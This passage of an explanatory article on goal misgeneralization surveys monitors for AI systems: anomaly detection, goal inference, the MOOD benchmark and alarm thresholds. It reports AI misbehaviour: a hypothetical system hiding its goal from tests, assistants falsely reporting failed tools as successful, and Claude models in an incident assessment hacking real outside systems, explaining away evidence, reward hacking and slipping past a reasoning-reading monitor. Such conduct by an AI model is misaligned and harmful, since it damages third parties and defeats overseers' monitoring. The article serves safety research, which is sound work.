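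The quirky models differ from the coin agent in the same way. They learn both rules in training, and the experimenters then build the trusted set from Alice's cases alone. In one of Mallen and colleagues' tasks, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and Bob's rule is to look for words such as "not". To imitate goal misgeneralization more closely, an experiment would use a single character and training examples in which every contradiction happened to contain such a word. The model might then learn Bob's rule for everything. It would then misjudge a contradiction without such a word because it was applying the same rule that had produced all its correct answers.

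ARC discusses an intermediate case, in which a system wants to maximise the number of paperclips and has worked out that it must make accurate predictions during training to survive. After deployment, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the network are active in both periods. But during training the predictions vary because the system's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed, and after deployment they vary because of its strategy. ARC hopes a detector could pick up this difference. There is no such difference to detect in the coin agent, because its policy never changes.

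The best reply is that the detector should explain why going right earned reward, rather than why the agent goes right. In training, running to the right-hand end earned reward because the coin was there and the agent touched it. When the coin is somewhere else, this explanation fails, and the alarm can go off even though the agent's reasons haven't changed.

This version could distinguish two agents that behaved identically in training, which no monitor that receives only inputs can do. If an agent pursues the coin, it earned its reward because it heads for the coin wherever the coin is. That explanation still holds when the coin moves, so the agent with the right goal would not trigger an alarm.

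But the detector would need a separate model of the game that represents the coin and predicts the reward correctly, because the agent's own features apparently omit the coin and its critic predicts reward at the end wall with or without one. For the dinner robot, the detector would need a model that can tell whether a plate is dirty.

Someone also has to find the right explanation. The agent may have reached the coin in training because it heads for the coin, or only because the coin was at the end. Both explanations fit every training episode, so telling them apart requires examining the network's weights or running new tests. If engineers could tell from the weights that the agent ignores the coin, they could retrain it before deployment and would have less need for a monitor. A monitor would be most useful if a program could find and check such explanations but people couldn't understand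 them. That is roughly what ARC hoped to achieve.

### Inferring the goal from choices

An observer can also ignore the network's internals and ask which goal would best explain what the agent does. The formal definition of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues includes a way to do this. After comparing the agent explanation of a recorded path τ with the device explanation, it updates the probability of each possible goal R by Bayes' rule:

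η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × η(R).

Here η(R) is the probability of goal R before the path τ is observed, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take the path. Observing the path shifts probability toward the goals that make it more likely.

In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, every accessible square was equally likely to be the goal. The model of an agent took the best step towards its goal except for occasional random moves, and the model of a device responded in a fixed way to whatever was directly in front of it.

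Suppose an observer considers two goals for the coin agent, "reach the coin" and "go right", and assumes that the agent takes the step that suits its goal 90 percent of the time. While the coin is to the agent's right, the same step suits both goals, so the observer can't tell them apart however many steps it watches. Once the coin is behind the agent, a step to the right has a probability of 0.9 under "go right" and 0.1 under "reach the coin", so each such step multiplies the odds in favour of "go right" by nine.

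| Steps right with the coin behind | Chance of "go right", starting at 50% | Chance of "go right", starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 45% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 98.5% |

Langosco and colleagues connect this to *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to recover a reward from behaviour. Some rewards can't be told apart because they always favour the same acts, such as a reward and its double. Others favour different acts, but only in situations the observer hasn't recorded. Goal misgeneralization can arise when the agent first meets those situations at test time.

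In deployment, the evidence is therefore the agent's own wrong choice, and whether that evidence comes in time depends on how soon harm follows. When the dinner robot reaches for a porcelain cup, the hot water may be twenty minutes away, which leaves time to stop the robot even after several such choices. If it picks up a hearing aid and drops it into a sink full of water, there may be only one choice to observe. Goal inference can still work earlier than a check on outcomes, because it can use the robot's movement toward an object as well as what happens to the object afterward.

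Unlike a shift monitor, it also needs a list of possible goals that includes the wrong one, and outside a small grid it is hard to write a useful list with sensible starting probabilities. The observer must know which choice the intended goal calls for, so a monitor that can't tell clean porcelain from dirty can't infer the robot's goal from seeing it pick up a piece. These conditions are easier to meet when someone has stated the goal in words. In Srivastava and Aqlan's test on a robot whose instructions changed midway, the best monitor estimated which task the robot was pursuing and compared it with the instruction.

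### Staging the conflict beforehand

Before deployment, designers can create situations in which the goals lead to different choices, using a simulator where a wrong choice does no harm. Langosco and colleagues let the coin agent run through the end wall, which distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall". They also made an agent choose between a gem and a line.

Brown and Young did this on a much larger scale. Twelve of their 108 agents learned to fetch one kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 started the same way and then had a second stage of training with a red or black target. The tests used 24 kinds of object, including a colour and two shapes that no training target had. Every agent went through 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of objects.

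The scores that summarise an agent's preferences, one per object, give the chance that it reaches object A before object B:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Twenty-four scores can reproduce 276 results only if the preferences are coherent. They could not fit an agent that usually chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the rest with 89.7 percent accuracy. That figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze.

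So a designer can predict many of an agent's choices from a sample of staged ones. This could also reduce false alarms. A shift monitor reacts to every new object because it can't distinguish the ones that will draw the agent away from its intended goal. If the scores show that an agent meant to collect red things would go past a red ring to reach a blue cross, the monitor can ignore most new objects and raise the alarm when those two appear together. Nobody seems to have built such a monitor, and it would work only for new objects made up of features that the tests had covered.

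Brown and Young also predicted preferences from the training history alone. Their model gives each colour and shape a hidden value, simulates how training would change those values, and adds them up for each object. For an agent with a single training target, and leaving out a small starting value, the result is

value of an object = (1/τ) × (similarity of the object to the target) / (similarity of the target to itself),

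where τ is now a fitted constant of about 0.70. The similarities are also fitted, and they reflect how strongly the network learns from each feature. For a red cross as the target, they come to about 12.6 for the target itself, 7.9 for a blue cross and 3.1 for a red ring. The values of the last two are then 0.90 and 0.35, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red ring about 63 percent of the time. Crosses are the feature that these networks learn from most strongly. If the target is a red diamond, the same calculation slightly favours a red ring over a blue diamond.

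With 57 fitted numbers for all the agents together, the model named the preferred object correctly in 88 percent of clear cases, or 79 percent when the comparison leaves out how often an agent reached neither object. Brown and Young measured both figures on the same agents they used to fit the model. For training procedures left out of the fitting, they report an average KL divergence of 0.153 between predicted and actual choices, compared with 0.368 for uniform guessing and 0.092 for scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices.

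An agent that had learned to fetch a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds afterwards. A version of the model that considered only the last training stage was correct 77 percent of the time instead of 88. A designer who knows only the most recent training task may therefore overlook a goal left over from an earlier one.

Predictions from training history can miss differences between agents with the same history, which staged tests of each agent can catch. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so their data can't show how large these differences are, but the agents in the gem-and-line maze differed a good deal. Testing each agent takes work, though. Brown and Young's full set of tests requires 27,600 episodes per agent, which is feasible in an eight-by-eight maze but impractical for a robot in a real kitchen.

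Staged tests also assume that the agent behaves in the test as it will in deployment. The coin agent cannot do otherwise, but ARC's paperclip system could recognise a test and make the choice its designers wanted, hiding its goal until it changed strategy. That change is the kind of event mechanistic anomaly detection is most likely to catch.

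## How well do shift monitors work on language models and agents?

Brown and Young knew every maze their agents had trained in, so they could tell which test mazes were new. Developers of large language models can rarely be as sure whether a conversation is new. These models learn to predict text from much of the written record, then go through several more stages of training. A conversation may be typical of the data used in one stage but unlike the data used in another.

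### Which training data?

The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers published every major stage of its training. The six stages were pre-training on general text, mid-training, an extension to long documents, fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The data can also change within a stage. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the developers of Hunyuan-Large trained it on the best 5 percent of its earlier data, then on a mixture that was one-quarter long text from books and code.

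A harmful request written in a simple cipher may well resemble something in the pre-training data, since ciphers appear on many web pages. But if the examples that taught the model to refuse were all in plain English, the request is new relative to the refusal training data, which matters most here.

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model from scratch on simple stories without typing errors, then adding errors to the test stories. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so *OODBench* (2026), a collection of unusual test images, relies on indirect evidence for such models, namely how little the images overlap with the training data of open models.

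Things other than the inputs can also shift. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because a test resembles its pre-training data, but fail when its goal or its way of interacting with users changes.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* by training their own monitors. They left several known kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data, then tested whether the monitors could detect them. They call the benchmark MOOD, for "Misalignment Out Of Distribution".

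The basic monitor is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned on 85,164 conversations to estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. The prompts came from an existing collection, a language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model judged how harmful each response actually was. The guard models' pre-training data may have included text about the kinds of misbehaviour missing from the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because guard models learn what counts as unsafe mainly from the later stages of training.

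They then tested four types of OOD detector:

- **Ensemble.** Five guard models score the conversation, and the highest score counts.
- **Perplexity.** A language model fine-tuned on safe conversations measures how surprising the text is.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** The detector measures how far the guard model's activations are from those for safe training conversations.
- **Instruction-tuned model.** A general-purpose model receives a set of written principles and rates how certain it is that the conversation follows them.

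For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is usually defined as

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)].

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

To combine a detector with the guard model, Feng and colleagues added the scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score.

They chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, so the choice required no examples of the new kinds. They set every threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations would trigger an alarm.

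The table shows the percentage of conversations flagged by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

| Test set | What is unusual | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) | Prompt | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | Prompt | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
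| Hidden use of tools | Prompt | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | Prompt | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | Response | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | Response | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling the user | Response | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Neither | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | Language | 0.0 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 97.8 |

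Feng and colleagues report that OOD detection raised average recall from 39 to 45 percent. That average includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the guard model already handled well. On the seven new kinds alone, average recall rose from 31 percent to 38 percent with the Mahalanobis distance and to 39 percent with both detectors, so the monitor still missed about six in ten of the conversations it was meant to catch.

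The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its five members gave nearly the same scores. The instruction-tuned model also did badly on its own. It occasionally rated ordinary safe conversations very poorly, so keeping false alarms at 1 percent required an extreme threshold.

The paper claims that adding OOD detection helps more than making the guard model 20 times larger. This claim is based on the Qwen2.5 models, where a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average recall of 29.3 percent alone and 36.7 percent with both detectors, while one with 32 billion parameters reached 36.0 percent alone. The margin is small, and the Gemma models don't show the same pattern. The smallest Gemma guard model reached 34.8 percent with both detectors, less than the 38.8 percent that the medium-sized one reached alone. OOD detection adds little compute, but these results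 don't establish that it can generally replace a better guard model.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. In a separate comparison, whose averages differ slightly from the main ones, the Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 33.7 to 34.9 percent when 0.5 percent of ordinary safe conversations triggered an alarm. When 2 percent did, it raised recall from 44.1 to 56.3 percent.

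### Unusual prompts and unusual responses

In the scheming, sycophancy and controlling sets, the prompts are of the same kind as in training, and only the assistant's responses are new. A monitor that received only the prompts would flag about 1 percent of these conversations, the same rate as for ordinary safe ones. The MOOD detectors could do better because they also read the response. This makes them partly monitors of behaviour, which can raise an alarm only after the model has written at least some of its response. That may be soon enough if the system withholds the response until the monitor has checked it.

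In the other four sets, the prompts themselves are unusual, so an input monitor has something to detect. Yet the detectors did worst on these sets, apart from jailbreaks. Recall on the insecure code never exceeded 2 percent, about what flagging 1 percent of conversations at random would achieve.

Feng and colleagues explain part of this by looking at individual tokens. A sycophantic response is full of unlikely flattery, but a false report about a failed tool may contain only a few surprising words. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens and each has a probability of one half. If 100 of them instead have a probability of 1 percent, perplexity rises from 2 to 5.3. If only 10 do, it rises to 2.2, which could easily be normal variation.

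For the Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues found that the guard model's activations for ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and that many of the new kinds of conversation also fell near that line. They suggest that the model's features had lost distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data, as in Li and colleagues' animal classifier. But using activations from the original pre-trained model, which had not had this training, raised average recall by only about one point.

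The Mahalanobis distance responded strongly to Swahili, even in harmless conversations. The monitor that uses it flagged 98.4 percent of the harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, but only 1.8 percent of the insecure code. A company with many Swahili-speaking users could hardly use the monitor as it is.

Adding just 20 Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced the false-positive rate to 7.6 percent and left average recall unchanged. Developers can remove a whole class of false alarms this way, but they have to repeat the process for each new class and judge correctly each time that the inputs are harmless.

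Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on six of the new kinds and compared it with six guard models each trained on one of them, testing both approaches on the seventh kind. When the seventh kind was scheming, the single model flagged 82 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the six models together. They did equally well on sycophancy, and the single model did worse on jailbreaks. More varied training therefore helps with some unforeseen failures, but developers can't rely on it.

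### Which of these resemble goal misgeneralization?

None of the seven sets is a documented case of goal misgeneralization. MOOD consists of finished conversations, with no record of how training rewarded the assistant. However, some sets have a similar structure.

Deception about tools comes closest to goal misgeneralization. Feng and colleagues give an example in which every tool call in the monitor's training data succeeds. In the test, a call to create a music playlist fails, and the assistant tells the user that the playlist is ready. An assistant trained only on successful calls could have learned either to report what happened or to announce success, since both would have earned the same reward. If it announces success after a failure, it is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The guard model makes a similar mistake, since it has learned to treat tool calls as safe. This is also one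 of the sets on which the monitors did worst, with recall below 3 percent for every combination in the table. The deception could have other causes, including the reward itself. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on users' feedback led models to deceive users about failed calls.

Jailbreaks resemble goal misgeneralization if the model has learned to refuse harmful requests only in the form they took in training, because it then answers a disguised request as competently as ever. The monitors did much better on jailbreaks, but jailbreak prompts are conspicuous because someone has deliberately made them strange. Goal misgeneralization can occur in situations as ordinary as a clean plate on a dinner table.

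Extreme sycophancy is more often a sign of a wrong reward than of goal misgeneralization, because people may give higher ratings to answers that flatter them. Scheming could result from a misgeneralized goal, but in MOOD's examples the assistant writes out its full malicious plan, which makes the scheming easier for a monitor to detect. The insecure code comes from a dataset that other researchers had used to train models to misbehave, so a model trained on it would be doing what its training rewarded.

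MOOD also lacks the comparison that matters most for goal misgeneralization, a set of conversations in which a tool fails and the assistant honestly reports it. A detector that flagged the deceptive conversations might be reacting to the error message, and would then flag an honest assistant just as often. The unfamiliar names in the "quirky" models' prompts raised a similar doubt.

### From a score to an alarm

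A monitor for a live conversation or an agent has to decide at every step whether to raise the alarm. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested whether this decision requires elaborate statistics. After each step, a separate model, the *verifier*, estimates how likely the output is to be safe. The simplest monitor raises the alarm the first time this estimate falls below a fixed threshold.

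To choose the threshold, they used finished sequences with known outcomes. If the threshold would have flagged k of n safe sequences, it is acceptable when

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest tolerable chance of a false alarm per sequence. With 99 safe sequences and ε at 5 percent, the threshold may flag at most four. This limits the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version limits it for nearly all of them.

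The alternative was a sequential test, which learns how verifier scores usually develop in good and bad sequences. At each step, it calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a bad sequence than in a good one. In its basic form, it raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/ε. CUSUM adds up the same kind of evidence on a logarithmic scale.

On mathematics problems, the sequential tests caught more wrong solutions, but the fixed thresholds raised their alarms earlier, after about half of the solution. The fixed thresholds caught more harmful conversations in one collection, and a sequential test caught more in another. Schirmer and colleagues averaged each monitor's delay only over the sequences it caught, so the fixed thresholds may seem faster partly because they missed hard cases, where evidence may come late.

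The quality of the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful responses with a verifier trained for the task, but fewer than 80 percent with a general-purpose one. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with the model's confidence in its words, recall fell from over 90 percent to about 50 percent at a false-alarm limit of 30 percent. This fits earlier evidence that low confidence is a weak sign of error.

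These monitors don't measure novelty, and their guarantee assumes that the calibration and deployment data come from the same distribution. Goal misgeneralization arises when that assumption fails. A verifier, like the coin agent's critic, could also rate a wrong action highly, and no threshold would correct that.

The calibration can fail in practice, too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) examined monitors that use a language model's activations to predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Each test case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, yet at the threshold meant for 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. Thresholds meant for 10 percent produced false alarms in 19 to 20 percent of cases. Gao had required 40 unsafe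 cases in advance, two more than the test included, so the exact recall is uncertain.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 8 percent of safe attempts score above every unsafe attempt, and the other 92 percent score below all of them. The AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that flags only 5 percent of safe attempts is higher than every unsafe attempt's score, so it catches none of them.

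Agents make this harder because they take many steps. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of ten independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An operator should therefore limit the false-alarm rate per task rather than per step, which requires many safe tasks for calibration. Gao calculates that an engineer needs at least 59 independent safe tasks to be 95 percent confident that a threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below 5 percent. One of the benchmarks had only 23 available, so the procedure could not set a threshold.

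Combining an agent's steps into one score creates the opposite problem. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) represented each step of an agent's plan as a list of numbers, averaged the lists and applied standard outlier detectors. The best detector caught 57 percent of faulty plans, because the average hid one or two bad steps among many good ones. A purpose-built model that read the steps in order and compared them with the assigned task caught 91 percent. In most of these tests, another language model inserted the bad steps, such as looking for new apps to download while changing a phone contract. An agent with a wrong goal might produce a more coherent plan. Performance also declined on plans longer than ten steps, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation-based monitors perform worse on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

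### A familiar exercise connected to real systems

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases where its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected.

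A shift monitor that read only the prompt would probably have detected nothing unusual. The prompt described a familiar kind of exercise, and its false statement about the internet was worded like a true one. The change was in the effects of the model's actions.

Unlike the plates, the outside systems soon gave evidence of the change. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the replies it had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1 percent of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly identified the system as real. A monitor reading the replies could have had something to detect, even though the prompt looked normal.

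This may be goal misgeneralization, but that classification requires a correct training reward and a wrong goal, and the evidence on both is mixed. A simulation has no outsiders to harm, so "complete the exercise" and "complete the exercise without harming outsiders" earn the same reward there. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, and that its models may therefore tend to conclude that they are in one.

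The first difficulty is that the models may have had a mistaken belief instead of a wrong goal. Anthropic tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. When researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the model's reasoning acknowledged that it might be in about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, but the share of runs in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. It stopped using its original route only when told unambiguously that the system was live. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain its behavior.

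A wrong goal explains other results less well. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but believed it was part of the exercise. It acted against the target in 69 percent of reruns, in 23 percent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when the operator forbade it. Another model's assigned target had disappeared, and when Anthropic gave the model a way to abandon the exercise, it always did so within a few steps. The coin agent, by contrast, ran past the coin whatever else was on the screen.

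The reward may also have been wrong. Anthropic found flawed training tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable and models tried reckless or dishonest alternatives, sometimes on the grounds that the website was only simulated. This happened in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes. Anthropic also suspects that *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming, is the main reason some models tried to break out of simulated test environments more often than others. None of Anthropic's production models carried out a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face, but a model deliberately trained to hack rewards did in 38 percent of runs.

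However, reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence did not become more common during reinforcement learning, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it directly. Adding training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting legitimate limits made such reasoning less common. Anthropic found no single root cause and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. These findings are not enough to classify the incidents as goal misgeneralization, but they don't rule it out as a contributing cause.

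The false statement in the prompt can't explain every such incident either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access.

For three of the four incidents, Anthropic also tested which of its existing monitors would have caught them. These monitors check whether an action is dangerous or permitted, and don't measure novelty. The table gives the share of actions or turns that each monitor would have flagged.

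| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Classifier that checks an agent's actions before they run | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Language model that reviews transcripts afterwards | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, but only because the model had written about the harm |

The cyberattack classifiers did well on all three, but they also flag legitimate security exercises. Anthropic doesn't use them in such tests because they would flag too much. They detect that an attack is under way, which was true from the start of these tests, but not that its target has changed from a fictional company to a real one.

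The reviewing model failed on Mythos 5 for a different reason. The transcript included Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, so the reviewer treated the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to 50 percent. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can therefore make the same mistakes as the agent.

Anthropic has since built monitors to block attempts to leave the test environment, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. The monitors target a failure the company already knew about, so this is little evidence that they would catch an unforeseen one. Finding past incidents also took a lot of work. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts for closer review, which found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

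The time available for an alarm varied greatly between the incidents. Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action, settled on its plan before the 70th and published the harmful software at about the 1,400th. An alarm when it first reached the internet would have come more than a thousand actions before it published the software. Opus 4.7 spent over 1,800 actions on the intended target before it found the real company, and about 25 actions later it was downloading the email addresses of that company's users.

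## What has to happen after an alarm for harm to be prevented?

Once Claude Opus 4.7 had found the real company, an alarm would have left about 25 actions in which to stop it. An alarm prevents nothing by itself. Someone or something has to decide what to do, take control, and bring the system into a state where it does no more damage. That works only if

detection delay + decision + takeover + time to reach a safe state < time to harm.

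### A time budget

Suppose the dinner robot's monitor takes 17 seconds to detect a change. The owner takes five minutes to notice the message and check the camera, then ten seconds to press "stop", and the robot takes three seconds to put down what it is holding. The robot therefore stops after 330 seconds. That is soon enough to save the porcelain, because the hot water starts only after twenty minutes, but the hearing aid is in the sink after thirty seconds. Instant detection would save only 17 seconds, so the robot would still stop too late to save the hearing aid. A robot that paused without waiting for its owner would stop after 20 seconds, before the hearing aid reached the sink.

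The time budget ran out in a real crash in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash was not goal misgeneralization, because Uber had not programmed the car to react to jaywalkers, according to Smart Cities Dive. But the sequence from detection to takeover is the same as for any alarm. The distances in the table assume a constant 39 mph, the car's speed just before impact.

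| Seconds before impact | Event | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Sensors detect the pedestrian | 98 m |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency, alerts the operator and holds back braking for one second | 21 m |
| About 1 | Operator looks up at the road | 17 m |
| 0.02 | Operator begins to steer | 0.3 m |

If hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, it had to start braking about 1.25 seconds before impact to stop in time. The car had first detected Herzberg more than four seconds before that point. In that time, its software labelled her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it couldn't predict her path.

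Braking as soon as the software detected the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 7 mph. After the one-second delay, immediate hard braking would have reduced it only to about 36 mph. The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. But a handover that begins about a second before impact would be difficult even for an attentive driver.

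### Four responses and where they fail

Stopping doesn't require anyone to know the right action, but it can still be unsafe. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and someone had to retrieve at least 63 of them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen cars could block roads after an earthquake or during a fire. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later told its cars to pull over and park. A parked car is much safer than one stopped in an intersection, but parking takes longer than stopping.

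The blackout also made it harder to hand decisions to a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could often cope with the change. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion.

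If cars send 60 requests a minute and staff can answer only 40, 1,200 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another half hour. A company that staffs for the average number of alarms will have too few people when a shift affects the whole fleet.

Someone also has to decide when to return control to the agent. Danesh and colleagues include that decision in their benchmark and note that the expert's involvement causes a further distribution shift, because the agent never trained with an expert. For example, if the owner puts the porcelain away and presses "resume", the robot may face a half-cleared table unlike any in the test kitchen.

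A simpler backup controller can act faster than a person. The Uber car had an automatic braking system, but it was off when the car crashed, as Fortune (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings. False alarms also influenced the main system. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's engineers added the one-second delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres when nothing was wrong. A backup that brakes hard at every false alarm is dangerous in traffic.

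For goal misgeneralization, the backup must also not share the wrong goal. A smaller network trained in the same test kitchen would probably load the porcelain too. A hand-written rule to put things down on the nearest flat surface avoids that problem, but it could still cause harm if that surface is a hot stove.

The narrowest response is to hold back only the actions that nobody can undo. The robot could go on clearing the table but wait for approval before it starts the hot wash, so a false alarm about a new tablecloth would only delay the dishes. This works only if waiting is safe, and in Tempe the software held back the action that could have saved Herzberg.

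Preventing harm also requires a list of irreversible actions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes earlier work on learning such a list from the order of events: if one state always comes before another, the change is probably irreversible. In the test kitchen, dirty plates became clean and were dirty again the next evening. A robot that learned from this would conclude that washing is reversible, but it would have no evidence about whether that holds for hand-painted cups.

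### What theory guarantees for an agent that asks for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor for help in a setting where a single mistake may be permanent. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input x and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor what it would do and does that. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these chances over all the steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the agent's.

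The agent never observes μ, because in real life it would learn only whether a catastrophe happened. The aim is for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question to approach zero as T grows.

The main assumption is *local generalization*. With m(x) for the mentor's action on input x, there must be a constant L such that

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

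In words, advice that the mentor gave in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

That isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and lets the safe action differ from one to the next, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, but over all the steps the agent's chance of avoiding one falls to roughly 1 in 77,000.

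The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs not to concentrate too heavily on a few possibilities. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows a policy drawn according to these weights, which keeps mistakes rare. To keep each mistake small, it asks the mentor instead when the current input is too far from every earlier question to which the mentor gave the action that the drawn policy would take.

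If n numbers describe each input, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor will also be careless.

In that model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of inputs, which leaves out cases where an early act determines everything that follows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with two untried actions. One leads to "Heaven", where reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. An agent that has entered Hell makes no further mistakes, because none of its actions can change its reward. The paper therefore compares the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start.

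The proof splits the loss in reward into the part from reaching worse states than the mentor and the part from choosing worse actions in the states reached. Their sum is at most T + 1 times the extra danger added up over all steps. This total shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so the loss grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). That is slower than T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The limit on the number of questions grows at the same rate as the loss.

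The rate is slow when n is large. Leaving out constants, the share of steps with a question is T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives these values:

| Numbers per input (n) | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 8, as in the moon-landing game | 46% | 10¹⁸ |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

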